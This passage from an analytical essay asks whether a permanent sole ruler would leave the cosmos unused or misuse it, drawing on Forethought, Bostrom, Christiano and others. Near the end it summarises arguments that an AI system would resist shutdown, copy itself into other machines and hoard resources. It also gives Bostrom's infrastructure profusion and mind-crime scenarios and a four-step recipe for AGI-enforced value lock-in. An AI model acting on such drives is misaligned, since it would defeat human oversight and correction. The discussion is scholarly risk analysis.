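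Such rulers contradict the claim that powerful people are mostly self-regarding. Whether they contradict the third premise depends on their doctrine. A ruler who wants every country on Earth to adopt communism can in principle achieve that goal, and may then see no reason to go further. But a ruler who believes that their race must have ever more territory, or their faith ever more believers, has a goal that can never be completed.

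A ruler's aims can also expand with success. Genghis Khan seems at first to have wanted to rule only Mongolia. As he conquered more, he and his followers came to believe that Heaven had given him the whole world, and they treated anyone who denied it as an enemy. So what a ruler wants on the way to power may be a poor guide to what she would want if she controlled the galaxy.

Fanatics can leave the stars empty for another reason. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes their preferences as fussy, because they may regard almost every possible way of living as immoral, including many in which people would flourish. A ruler of this kind might care intensely about distant galaxies and still waste them by keeping settlers at home, so that nobody could practise heresy beyond his reach.

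A ruler might also do much worse than waste his resources. The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries that measured how many consistently wanted the wicked punished forever. Respondents counted only if they agreed that humanity should create hell if it did not exist, said separately that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% met all these conditions, and in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25% did. Many respondents may have been repeating religious teaching or venting anger, and their answers don't show that they would create a hell if they could. But if even a few meant it, a ruler chosen at random could be one of them.

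Such a hell would need few resources at first. If the condemned were 1% of ten billion people and existed as software, the stored energy of one star's light could in theory run them for about 10²⁷ years, on Bostrom's figures. But a ruler who wanted the punishment to last literally forever would eventually need every star. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, his world could fall far below zero, and most people would then much prefer a lazy ruler.

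### Leaders who want to fill space

Several people who already own rockets or run AI companies say they want life or minds to spread beyond Earth. When SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, he described the aim as extending "the light of consciousness" to the stars. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he would love to see a trillion people living in the solar system, most of them in giant space stations. He said there would then be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any time.

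Heads of AI companies have made similar remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *Wired* in 2025 that if all went well, people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". OpenAI's Sam Altman speculated on a podcast the same year about building a Dyson sphere to power data centres. By contrast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic left space travel out of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on what AI could do for humanity, to avoid sounding like science fiction. He wrote about curing diseases, ending poverty and perhaps doubling the human lifespan, all of which the president's subjects already have.

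These statements are good evidence that powerful people today think about space and that some see settlement as worthwhile in itself, but they are weaker evidence of unlimited aims. Bezos's trillion people would outnumber the president's subjects a hundred to one, but they would all live around the same star. Altman's Dyson sphere would also use only one star. Musk has often justified his plan for a city of a million people on Mars as insurance against a disaster that destroys civilisation on Earth, and a few well-separated settlements would provide most of that insurance. Hassabis talks about a whole galaxy, but that is one of 20 billion.

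His phrase and Musk's could be shorthand for something larger. Neither man has said how many galaxies he would like to see settled, who should live there, what he would give up to make it happen, or what he would do if the settlers wanted to govern themselves. A ruler could sincerely want consciousness to spread and still keep everyone near Earth, because distant colonies might become rivals.

Such things are also easy to say. A grand mission attracts engineers and investors, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Bezos's spending is stronger evidence that he means what he says. In 2017 he said he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon stock a year to fund Blue Origin, which then had very few customers. People seldom spend that much for so long on something they don't care about, though he may also have hoped for a profitable business or wanted to beat Musk.

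Even a sincere wish to fill the universe with minds would not guarantee a good result. Musk talks about consciousness and Bezos talks about geniuses, but neither has said much about how happy the settlers should be.

### Who wins power, and who keeps it

Bain and Bongiorno's survey suggests that power attracts people with unlimited wants. Power may also attract people with darker traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, discuss four that often occur together: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for power or wealth), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that people with these traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because the traits often come with an obsession with power or fame and can help people get it.

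Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, but they acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. Researchers can't give personality tests to dictators who have died, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, who may differ from those clever and self-controlled enough to avoid it. There are counterexamples, such as Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Mikhail Gorbachev, who held great power in autocratic systems and used it comparatively well.

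Gorbachev's case also suggests that the need to keep power selects leaders a second time. He loosened his control over the Soviet Union and lost his office within a few years. Leaders who are willing to share power or retire drop out of the pool of potential permanent rulers. Those who remain are likely to want control more than most, though we can't infer from this what they want it for.

How easily a ruler could be satisfied depends on which of these traits he has. Someone who wants to dominate everyone has nothing left to win once nobody can resist him. A narcissist is harder to satisfy. According to Althaus and Baumann, Hitler, Stalin and Mao spent enormous resources on cults of personality, and a narcissist with the technology to create digital minds could have as many worshippers as his computers could run. The admiration of ten billion people might be enough for him, or he might get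 used to it and want more. A sadist might likewise be content with a few victims, or want enough to fill a galaxy.

Selection therefore weakens the third premise, but mostly by making cruel or self-glorifying uses of the cosmos more likely, and much less by producing rulers who would use it well. Good advice may not help either. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that malevolence and fanaticism could survive prolonged thought, since sadists enjoy cruelty for its own sake and fanatical doctrines forbid followers to question them.

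Heirs are a partial exception, because they don't have to win their power or wealth. Cecilia Conrad, who runs the philanthropic organisation Lever for Change, told Forbes that people who didn't make their own fortunes often seem less attached to the money and more willing to give it away boldly, according to IBTimes UK. Political heirs are not always gentler, though. Althaus and Baumann's list of malevolent dictators includes Kim Jong-il, who inherited power in North Korea from his father. Still, a dynasty founded by someone with limitless ambitions could easily pass to a grandchild who wants a quiet life, unless the founder left AI systems in charge of carrying out the original plan.

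## Would cosmic wealth bring out a ruler's unlimited aims?

The president wants nothing more for her people or herself, but few real people have such simple wants. Most would like the world to be somewhat better, even if they spend nearly all their money on themselves. A ruler who had run out of private uses for resources could spend the rest only on these weaker wishes. She might then settle every galaxy within reach because there was nothing she would rather do with the resources. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, which is false if most rulers are like this.

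### Why a faint wish might be enough

Extra resources soon stop adding much to a person's own life, but someone who wants to help others can nearly always help more of them. Forethought therefore expects people to spend a growing share of each extra dollar on others as they get richer. In *Better Futures*, the edition with footnotes, MacAskill and Moorhouse express these two wants as a sum of two terms, one that levels off as private spending rises and one that grows in a straight line with spending on others.

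A linear aim is anything a person wants, moral or not, whose worth to that person grows in proportion to the resources spent on it. Suppose a ruler has private wants and one linear aim. Let *R* be her resources and *c* the part she spends on herself, both measured in comfortable incomes of $50,000 a year. She chooses *c* to maximise

ln(*c*) + *k*(*R* − *c*),

where *k* is the strength of the linear aim. One more unit of private spending adds about 1/*c* to her satisfaction and costs her *k*, because the aim gets one unit less. She gains by spending more on herself as long as 1/*c* is greater than *k*, and she loses by going further. The best *c* is therefore 1/*k*, and everything above that goes to the linear aim. If she has less than 1/*k*, she spends it all on herself. Once she has more, her private spending stays the same however large *R* becomes.

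For someone living on a comfortable income, *k* is the value of a dollar spent on the aim relative to a dollar spent on herself. A ruler whose *k* is one millionth would look like a perfect egoist on any ordinary salary, because she would keep up to $50 billion a year for herself before spending every further dollar on the aim. The table shows the share of her resources that would go to the aim, using the earlier rough conversion of starlight into income.

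| Strength of the aim (*k*) | World output today | The Sun's output | All 10²² reachable stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.95% | nearly all | nearly all |
| 10⁻¹² | nothing | nearly all | nearly all |
| 10⁻³⁰ | nothing | nothing | nearly all |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The logarithm is a generous assumption about private wants because it sets no upper limit on them. If those wants level off as fast as the happiness surveys suggest (η = 1.26), a ruler whose *k* is one millionth would keep about 58,000 comfortable incomes instead of a million.

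What people want while they are poor may therefore be weak evidence of what they would want with a galaxy. Forethought makes a similar point about bargaining. People with preferences of this kind could get most of what they want from a bargain struck today, because a few private goods would satisfy them. Once they are very rich, all their remaining wants are linear and much harder to satisfy. A politician could sincerely promise to be content with one solar system and later find that she wants more.

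### Do people give like this?

The formula predicts ordinary donors' behavior badly. If someone earns $50,000 and gives away 2% of it, her *k* must be about 1. If her income rose to $500,000, the formula predicts she would still keep about $49,000 and give away the rest, about 90%. Hardly anyone does this. MacAskill and Moorhouse report very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and within rich countries, richer people may even give a smaller share.

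Nau, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the explanation that donors buy the enjoyment of giving much as they buy other things, and the thousandth meal they provide means less to them than the first. Someone whose altruism had no diminishing returns would instead reach a point after which every further dollar went to others.

If so, we should replace the straight line with a curve. Suppose the ruler maximises ln(*c*) + *a* ln(*R* − *c*), so that both kinds of want level off at the same rate. She then does best to give away the share *a*/(1 + *a*), however much she owns. If *a* is 0.01, she gives away about 1% of her wealth, whether she owns a salary or the reachable universe. A constant share fits donors' behaviour much better than the straight line does.

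Even so, the objection would hold if the curves differed slightly. If private wants follow η = 1.26 while the wish to do good follows the logarithm, a ruler with every reachable star would keep only about one part in 40 million for herself, even with *a* at 0.01. The wish to do good only has to level off more slowly than everything else she wants, and need not be linear.

The behavior of the very rich doesn't rule out unlimited aims, but it gives no particular reason to believe in them either. Billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn, but they reinvest most of the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess in a footnote that gifts make up 20–50% of what billionaires actually spend. Present fortunes may also be too small to reveal a weak linear aim. A 5% return on Elon Musk's $839 billion would equal about 840,000 comfortable incomes, so if he had a linear aim with a *k*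 of one millionth, he would still spend nothing on it under the formula.

### When benevolence has a competitor

Suppose the ruler has two linear aims. She wants to do good, with a *k* of one millionth, and she wants monuments to herself, with a *k* of two millionths. Spending a unit of resources on monuments is worth twice as much to her as spending it on good deeds, even after the first billion monuments. She therefore keeps 500,000 comfortable incomes for herself and spends the entire surplus on monuments. She would still spend nothing on good deeds if her wish for monuments were only 1% stronger than her wish to do good.

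How her satisfaction grows with spending matters more than how strong each desire is at the start. Suppose instead that the first comfortable income she spends on monuments is worth a thousand times as much to her as one spent on good deeds, but her satisfaction from monuments grows only with the square root of the amount spent. She stops building after spending 250,000 comfortable incomes, a trivial part of one star's output, and spends the rest on good deeds.

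Technology can also determine which aim has the higher *k*, because *k* measures worth per unit of resources. If engineers learned to support a happy life with a third of the energy, the *k* of benevolence would triple and overtake that of monuments. But learning to build monuments with fewer resources would raise the *k* of monuments, and a ruler who cares more about monuments will probably tell her engineers to work on that.

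She might also find uses of resources that serve both aims. For example, monuments that house happy minds might achieve 90% of what the best pure monuments would and 60% of the good that the same resources could otherwise do. With her weights of two and one, each unit of resources would be worth 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, compared with 2 for a pure monument, so she would build only the combined kind. If the combination achieved only 70% and 50%, it would be worth 1.9 and she would build none. Forethought calls such combinations hybrid goods and doubts that they would often work for two linear aims, since the best way to pursue each is likely to be very specific.

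### Other wants without limit

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly. They see no reason why these should be altruistic, and they list several that are not. A ruler with such non-altruistic preferences would contradict the third premise just as a benevolent one would, but might not achieve much of value.

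A person who thinks 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000 has an unlimited aim. This is less common than the wish to live forever, because most people care less about pleasures in the distant future. Someone who values each year 1% less than the one before would value an eternity of bliss at about 100 undiscounted years, and 460 years would supply 99% of that. The value she places on a longer life is therefore limited, even though she never wants to die. There is no such limit for someone who values every year equally, or for an egoist who wants endless copies of himself and values each new copy as much as the first.

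A collector who wants to own galaxies for their own sake is an odder case, because ownership need not consume anything. If he only wants to own them, he could let trillions of people live there and lose nothing. If he wants them untouched, he will keep everyone out, leaving them as empty as the president does. Shrines are worse because they use up matter and, in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the builder knows that they benefit nobody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the wish to have more galactic-scale works of art than a rival, but a sole ruler has no rivals, except perhaps aliens.

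Ideological aims can also be unlimited, as can the wish for a nation or faith to grow forever. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) is fairly hopeful about parochial aims. He argues that wanting people with a particular trait to flourish isn't very different from wanting people to flourish, if the trait has no moral importance. On the total view, a galaxy full of happy members of one nation is worth as much as a galaxy full of equally happy strangers. A ruler who wanted endless happy compatriots might therefore achieve a large share of the attainable value, even without caring about anyone else.

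But the ruler has to want her people to be happy. Many nationalists want their people to be numerous, obedient or feared, and some faiths value worship far above enjoyment. Christiano warns of futures full of minds that crave survival but feel no joy, or of machines that feel nothing. A ruler who measured her nation's success by the size of its population might create such a future, because making people happy would take extra resources.

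MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, make a rough guess that altruists are perhaps ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand had the right kind of altruistic preferences, then one in a hundred of those with linear preferences would. Their guess was about a society in which many people bargain, where a 1% share of the resources could do a great deal of good. For a single ruler with linear preferences, it would mean a 99% chance that her strongest unlimited aim is something other than the right kind of altruism.

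### If every aim has a ceiling

Surplus resources go to whichever of a ruler's aims levels off most slowly, but all of those aims might have a ceiling. Moorhouse's scale-insensitive person, for example, is satisfied once her own part of the world is as she wants it and the rest isn't repugnant. In a footnote, he and MacAskill say their readers probably don't hold such a view. That is likely true of people who read long essays on the value of the future, but we know much less about the people who might seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think most people's views about better and worse futures probably can't be expressed as numbers at all, in which case none of these formulas describes those views exactly.

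Suppose the resources of *n* stars satisfy a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of a ruler's wish to do good, so that one star satisfies half of it and ten stars satisfy 91%. The 200 billion stars of the Milky Way would satisfy all but about five parts in a trillion, which is the most that all the other galaxies together could add. If her private wants were also nearly satisfied, almost any inconvenience would be a reason to leave the other galaxies alone. So would a one in a hundred billion chance that the people sent to settle them would one day return and overthrow her.

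The objection also assumes that the ruler already has the resources. The formula divides a given *R* between her private wants and her linear aim, but it doesn't show how hard she would work to increase *R*. Suppose she cares about *G*(ln(*c*) + *k*(*R* − *c*)), where *G* always rises but has a ceiling. She divides any given *R* as before, since whatever maximizes the expression in brackets also maximizes *G*. But each further galaxy adds less to her satisfaction than the last, so she might make no effort to get it.

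A gamble distinguishes the two kinds of ruler. A ruler can either keep the Milky Way for certain or accept a one-in-a-billion chance of all 20 billion reachable galaxies, with nothing if she loses. On average the gamble yields 20 galaxies, so a ruler who valued galaxies strictly in proportion to their number would take it, but very few people would. Their refusal doesn't show that they would waste galaxies they already owned, because a ruler with a bounded *G* would also refuse and still spend nearly everything she had on doing good.

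The president owns one star system, and settling the rest of the Milky Way would take time and involve some risk. A slightly benevolent ruler in her position might be willing to use a galaxy's resources to benefit other people, yet never send a ship to claim them unless self-replicating probes made the task nearly effortless.

### Wanting to do good and aiming at what is best

Even a ruler who spent the whole surplus on doing good might miss most of the good that was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a distinction from philosophy between promoting the good *de re* and promoting it *de dicto*. A person promotes the good *de re* if she pursues a particular thing she believes is good, such as helping the poor, and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. She promotes it *de dicto* if she wants to do whatever is best, and so would change what she does if she learned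 she was wrong.

Most benevolence is *de re*, meaning that it is directed at particular things. A ruler who loves wilderness might cover ten billion planets with forests and always believe that this was the best use of them. If the forests contained many suffering animals, she could make the universe worse than an empty one. Some philosophers find *de dicto* motivation, which is concern for goodness as such, unattractive and even fetishistic, because we expect a good person to care about her friends instead. But a ruler who cares only about particular things has no reason to look for better uses of her stars, and the things she loves would be the best ones only by coincidence.

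Christiano expects such mistakes to be modest. He thinks that if people bargained successfully over the long term, the result would probably be worse than his ideal by a factor of perhaps ten, but not a thousand. That estimate depends on a mixture of many people's values, and a single ruler's values could be much further from the average. Forethought is more pessimistic, even about people who share a moral theory. Two utilitarians who cared only about happiness could still disagree over which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's galaxies achieved only a small part of what they could.

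AI advisers could help a ruler who wants to do whatever is best. They might simulate billions of ways she could reflect, each lasting millions of years, and report where they led. But this advice can change a ruler's aims only if she wants it. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether those goals are mistaken. Similarly, someone choosing a birthday present for a partner might suspect that endless reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. An argument that would persuade a ruler after a million years of reflection may also fail to persuade her in an afternoon, much as a priest in ancient Sumer would have struggled to see why online privacy matters. If there are moral truths, she might find them alien and ignore them. If there are none, the result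 of her reflection would depend heavily on the values she started with.

### Would patient values win in the end?

Christiano gives a different reason to expect good aims to prevail, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People who care about the distant future save more, have children partly to shape it, and use political influence to affect institutions that will outlast them. He argues that over many generations they will come to control most resources, while people who care only about their own near future will lose influence. He thinks most of the long-term values that remain are fairly altruistic.

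Suppose two groups earn the same return on their investments, but patient people spend 1% of their wealth each year and impatient people spend 3%. The patient group's wealth then grows about two percentage points faster a year. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they own half of it after about 230 years and 99% after about 460.

Economic models support the general idea but complicate it. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) simulates households that differ in patience. The most patient household consumed the most when the model allowed default. In a version without default, a less patient household also kept its capital throughout, apparently because starting endowments mattered too. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) proves that in a model economy, a single investor eventually does nearly all the consuming. Which investor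 this is depends partly on attitudes to risk and on how strongly habits shape what people want, so patience need not be decisive.

Patient people are also not necessarily kind. Christiano himself observes that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to gather resources first. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of his argument, adds fanatics to a simple model of how groups spread. Altruists who care about the long term begin as 1% of the population, and if they spread 50% faster than short-sighted people, they make up 60% within ten steps. But if a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% spreads 20% faster than the altruists, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20%, then falls to about 1% after twenty steps on the critique's equation. According to the critique, fanatics are unlikely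 to keep such an advantage indefinitely, but it is equally implausible that altruists would always outpace every fanatical group.

Another objection in the critique is that patient people might not act decisively. Those who care most about the future have more reason to fear irreversible mistakes, so they may hesitate while someone with short-term goals reshapes institutions for her own benefit.

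Sole rule makes matters worse for patient savers, since the process needs time and competitors. If someone gains permanent control within the next few decades, patient savers will have had far less than 230 years to accumulate wealth. They could catch up afterwards only if the ruler let them keep property, buy stars and outbid her for the rest, and even then she could confiscate everything in a day.

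In a reply to a reader of *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano wrote that a competitor unable to reason about the future could probably win in the long run only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. A permanent seizure of power would also be irreversible, even if nobody died. Christiano also thought selection had so far favoured patience only weakly, because children and new employees never fully share their predecessors' values. Machines that copy values exactly could remove this obstacle for patient altruists, but they could also preserve the values of a ruler who wants only a quiet life.

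## Would the resources a ruler does not want lie unused?

The fourth premise, that nobody else will make good use of what the ruler does not want, doesn't follow from the third. A ruler with limited wants could ignore the other stars, occupy them for safety, let other people have them, or waste them.

| What happens to the surplus | Why a ruler might choose this | Who could use it later |
|---|---|---|
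| She leaves it alone | Using it brings trouble and no benefit | Anyone who reaches it, including aliens |
| She seizes and guards it | It makes her safer and keeps rivals out | Only someone the guards obey or cannot stop |
| She gives it up to others | She doesn't mind who has it, or she gets something in return | The people she gives it to |
| She spends it on things of little value | Whims, or careless orders to AI systems | Whoever inherits what is left |

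### Stars that nobody claims

The president leaves the other stars alone because she sees some risk in settling them and no point. But any one of the ten billion people she rules could start settling the galaxy by secretly launching a single self-replicating probe. If the chance of a successful launch were one in a million each year, somebody would probably manage it within a few million years, which is a short time in the life of a galaxy. The stars could stay unused for much longer than that only if somebody enforced it, and a ruler who was merely indifferent to them would have little reason to do so. The first person to succeed would probably be someone who badly wanted to, perhaps a philanthropist or a fanatic.

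Aliens might also use what she leaves. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50% if no civilisation from Earth does. Nobody knows how good alien societies would be, but if they were on average as good as human ones, this would cut the expected loss from the president's empty galaxies by up to half. A ruler who posted guards to keep aliens out would lose this possible benefit, so guarding a galaxy can be worse than ignoring it.

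### Why a contented ruler might take everything

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without careful design. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things only for the sake of playing chess, because more computing power would improve its play and it can't play when switched off. Omohundro's later post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) extends the point to any system that is trying to accomplish something, which would include a human ruler.

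A robot can always get better at chess, so it is no surprise that it keeps seeking resources. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more relevant example, an AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. This AI would not stop at a million, because it could never be completely certain that it had made them. The same is true in the version given by *Superintelligence 12*, another of the reading group's summaries, where the goal is only ten paperclips. Making itself slightly more certain would always be worth more to the AI than doing nothing, so it would keep building equipment to check. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, in which the AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for a goal that needed hardly any.

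The president wants her people to be safe and happy, but she can never be completely certain that they will stay so. Suppose her risk of losing her realm is 0.001/*n* when she controls *n* star systems. With one star the risk is one in a thousand, and with the Milky Way's 200 billion stars it is about five in a quadrillion. Each additional star makes her a little safer, so if safety were all she wanted and acquiring stars had no downside, she would always want more.

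But all the stars beyond the first can reduce her risk by at most one in a thousand. If the machines she sent to occupy them were more likely than that to turn against her, she would be safer without them. If her risk at home were only one in a billion, even a one-in-a-million chance of mutiny would be a reason to send none. A frightened ruler therefore has much more reason to seize the galaxies than one who feels secure.

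This also limits what Omohundro's argument can establish. In Bostrom's version, certain things, such as resources, would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goal for a wide range of possible goals. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of this idea to argue that AI systems will seek power. Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how large the increase is or what the agent must give up to get it. People with limited aims usually stop trying to make success more certain. Someone who has locked the front door may go back once to check it, but seldom ten times, because they would rather be asleep. A ruler's AI systems wouldn't need sleep, so she could start endless checking with one order and then forget about it.

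The number of stars a ruler needs also depends on what she fears. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a system could protect itself by spreading out copies, so that losing one would matter less. Protection against natural disasters takes very few stars. If each settlement had a 1% chance of destruction per century, independently of the others, a ruler with ten settlements would have a one in 10²⁰ chance of losing them all in the same century.

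Rivals, however, could build up their strength around any star the ruler wasn't watching. How much this threatens her depends largely on whether it is easier to attack a star system or to defend one. If defence is much easier, enemies elsewhere are little threat and she needs only the stars where her people live. If attack is easier, she has a strong reason to occupy every star before anyone else does, though she may then struggle to hold them.

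The energy required would hardly deter her. Forethought estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. On arrival, the machines could build a few sensors and weapons and then wait, so the galaxies would look almost as empty as before.

### Would she let anyone leave?

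A ruler's own subjects are the most likely source of rivals. Settlers might leave as loyal friends, but a few centuries later their descendants could have grievances and control the industry of a whole star. Ord expects that wars and ideologies could spread between distant settlements while they can still reach one another, so a civilisation would have to work hard to keep their goals in harmony. A ruler could avoid that work by keeping everybody at home.

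Japan's shogun did something similar in 1635. He banned his subjects from traveling abroad, and those already abroad from returning, on pain of death, partly to keep Christianity out. The policy lasted more than two centuries and collapsed after American warships came to demand that Japan open its ports. A ruler of the whole world would face no foreign power that could force such a change, unless one came from another star.

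In principle, a ruler could safely let people leave for the farthest seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies. These lie more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe, so no ship or signal from people who settled there could ever get back to her, and no enemy there could hurt her.

The difficulty is that even at nearly the speed of light, settlers would need billions of years to pass the halfway point, and until then they could stop at a nearer galaxy or turn back. The ruler could send AI guards to keep them moving, but she would have to trust the guards. She could also send only settlers whose minds she had designed to be loyal. They would pose less of a threat, but the value of their lives would depend on how she had designed them, and she might have considered only her own safety.

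### Ordinary wants nearby, grand ones far away

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2025, describes a way of dividing the cosmos that might please almost everyone. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as going to parties and raising children, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Limited resources are enough to satisfy mundane values, which mostly concern places near Earth and the near future. Exotic values have no such limit, and a galaxy billions of light years away serves them as well as a nearby one. The resources near Earth could therefore go to mundane values, and nearly everything else to exotic ones.

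The author imagines the result as a series of shells. On Earth, people still drive to school and work at ordinary jobs, but extreme poverty and factory farming are gone. Further out, people live for centuries, and beyond them are people with mechanical bodies and others who live in computer simulations. The outermost shells contain whatever arrangement of matter best serves some ideal, possibly with nobody there to experience it.

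A calculation in the essay shows why negotiators might agree to this. Suppose the mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, while the exotic side values them the other way round. Splitting everything equally gives each side 50.5 points, but if the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100.

The result changes if one ruler owns everything at the start. If she has only mundane values, the resources are worth 101 points to her, and the exotic side has nothing. By giving up the distant galaxies, she would lose 1 point and the exotic side would gain 100. She would refuse unless she cared at least a little about their gain or they could offer her something worth more than a point. They have almost nothing to offer because she already controls everything. If she valued the distant galaxies at exactly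 zero, she would lose nothing by giving them up, but even the slightest worry about the settlers would make her refuse.

The author includes autocracy among the ways the division might come about, but imagines an autocrat who gives similar weight to both kinds of values. Such a ruler would put the distant galaxies to exotic uses herself, so the third premise would be false of her.

The author thinks the division is unlikely even without assuming a single ruler. He or she estimates a 75% chance that resources will go to the values that care most about them, and a 50% chance that mundane and exotic values will have comparable influence when the division takes place. The author also estimates a 45% chance that the two will still want different resources by then, and a 30% chance that the division will last. Multiplying these gives about 5%, which the author considers reasonable but could easily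 revise.

The author's worry that aliens might leave too little for mundane values seems exaggerated. On Robin Hanson's model of fast-expanding aliens, humanity would meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years and end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even on the less favourable of the earlier estimates, ten billion people would need only 25 million stars to get nearly all the benefit they could from consumption, and a large galaxy has thousands of times as many.

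A commenter objected that the essay starts from an appealing future and works backwards to arguments for it. They would expect the winner of a fight over the cosmos to take everything and keep it. The commenter also pointed out that supporters of some utopias could not tolerate others. Someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering can't easily compromise with someone who thinks a world managed by AI is a kind of torture. The author accepted the criticism about working backwards, but replied that people who want to abolish suffering in nature usually care about its total quantity, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Disputes over sacred sites seemed to the author a more common problem, since two faiths can want different buildings on the same hill. One estimate in the comments was that the essay's utopia would still waste more than 90% of the value in the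 universe.

A sole ruler will give up the distant galaxies only if she neither wants them for herself nor minds how other people live there, which excludes anyone who regards unfamiliar ways of life as sinful. She must also be unafraid of the settlers. The essay proposes "firewalls" that stop information from passing inwards from the outer shells, which might reassure a ruler who feared dangerous ideas, but not one who feared weapons. Finally, somebody must want the galaxies and be able to ask for them.

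A ruler may feel safe because she has disarmed everyone else and filled her court with AI systems that never contradict her, but this can also make her hard to approach. Forethought expects that a dictator with advanced AI would probably rule over people designed to approve of the regime, in which case nobody would ask to leave. The best time to ask for unused resources may therefore be before she has won, while she still needs allies. They could demand the distant galaxies in exchange for their support and insist on AI systems that would hold her to the agreement. This would work only if she could not reprogram those systems once in power.

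### Waste by careless order

A ruler could also use up the surplus without benefiting anyone, for example by building monuments and shrines. This could happen even if she were not vain. *Stratified Utopia* mentions the possibility that someone with modest wants will give an AI system an open-ended instruction, such as to make as much money as possible. Carrying out that instruction would take ever more resources, even though the person who gave it wanted few. An order to make certain that her people were never in danger could have the same effect. She might not notice for thousands of years, because the construction would take place around distant stars while life at home remained pleasant.

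The machinery might also do harm. *Superintelligence 12* lists another of Bostrom's dangers, mind crime. An AI system trying to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail for them to have experiences, then delete them. A protective system might do this to predict rebellions. If it simulated frightened or suffering people around billions of stars, the result would be far worse than empty space on most moral views.

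Showing off is less likely to use up galaxies. *Stratified Utopia* argues that status depends on price rather than quantity, and that people today don't display their wealth by owning as much mass as possible. Distant galaxies would be cheap because there are so many of them, while land on Earth would be scarce and expensive. People seeking status would mostly compete for the land.

### What a delay costs

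If the ruler's arrangement eventually ends, less of the cosmos will be available than when it began. Ord calculates that the volume of the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, a figure he repeats in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, but it is a tiny fraction of the total.

| Delay before settlement | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
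|---|---|
| 1,000 years | about one in five million |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way |

The proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They include only galaxies that move out of reach, not the starlight wasted in the meantime, but many stars will keep shining for trillions of years.

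If the president lived for five hundred years and her ban on settlement ended when she died, the delay would therefore put about one part in ten million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Ord observes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people achieve in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. Five hundred peaceful years in which people thought carefully about how to use the cosmos might improve either one by much more than the one part in ten million needed to make up for the delay.

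The loss is large only if the ban lasts hundreds of millions of years or more. A regime with a constant annual risk of collapse would need that risk to be below one in a billion to have an even chance of lasting a billion years. China's Tang, Ming and Qing dynasties each lasted a little under three centuries, which implies an annual risk of about one in 280. The president's regime would need an annual risk roughly five million times lower.

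This arithmetic applies to resources that a ruler leaves alone. But a ruler who launches self-replicating probes can quickly do lasting damage, because the probes may keep guarding or consuming galaxies long after she is dead. Nobody can overtake a probe that travels at almost the speed of light and has a thousand-year start. Her successors could radio new orders to it, but those would work only if she had designed it to accept them. A short reign with a careless launch could therefore do far more damage than a million years of neglect.

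### How AI could make a regime last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), made a detailed case that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could keep a set of values in force almost indefinitely. Forethought recounts the argument in four steps:

- A dominant power writes down the rules it wants to preserve and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce them.
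- It gives the AGI control of the army and police, or makes every military and police robot obey the rules.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
- As the working AGIs learn and change, it regularly reloads the original to check that they have kept to their first goals.

The last step would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagreed about the American constitution. The rules could be very complex, or as simple as a ban on leaving the solar system.

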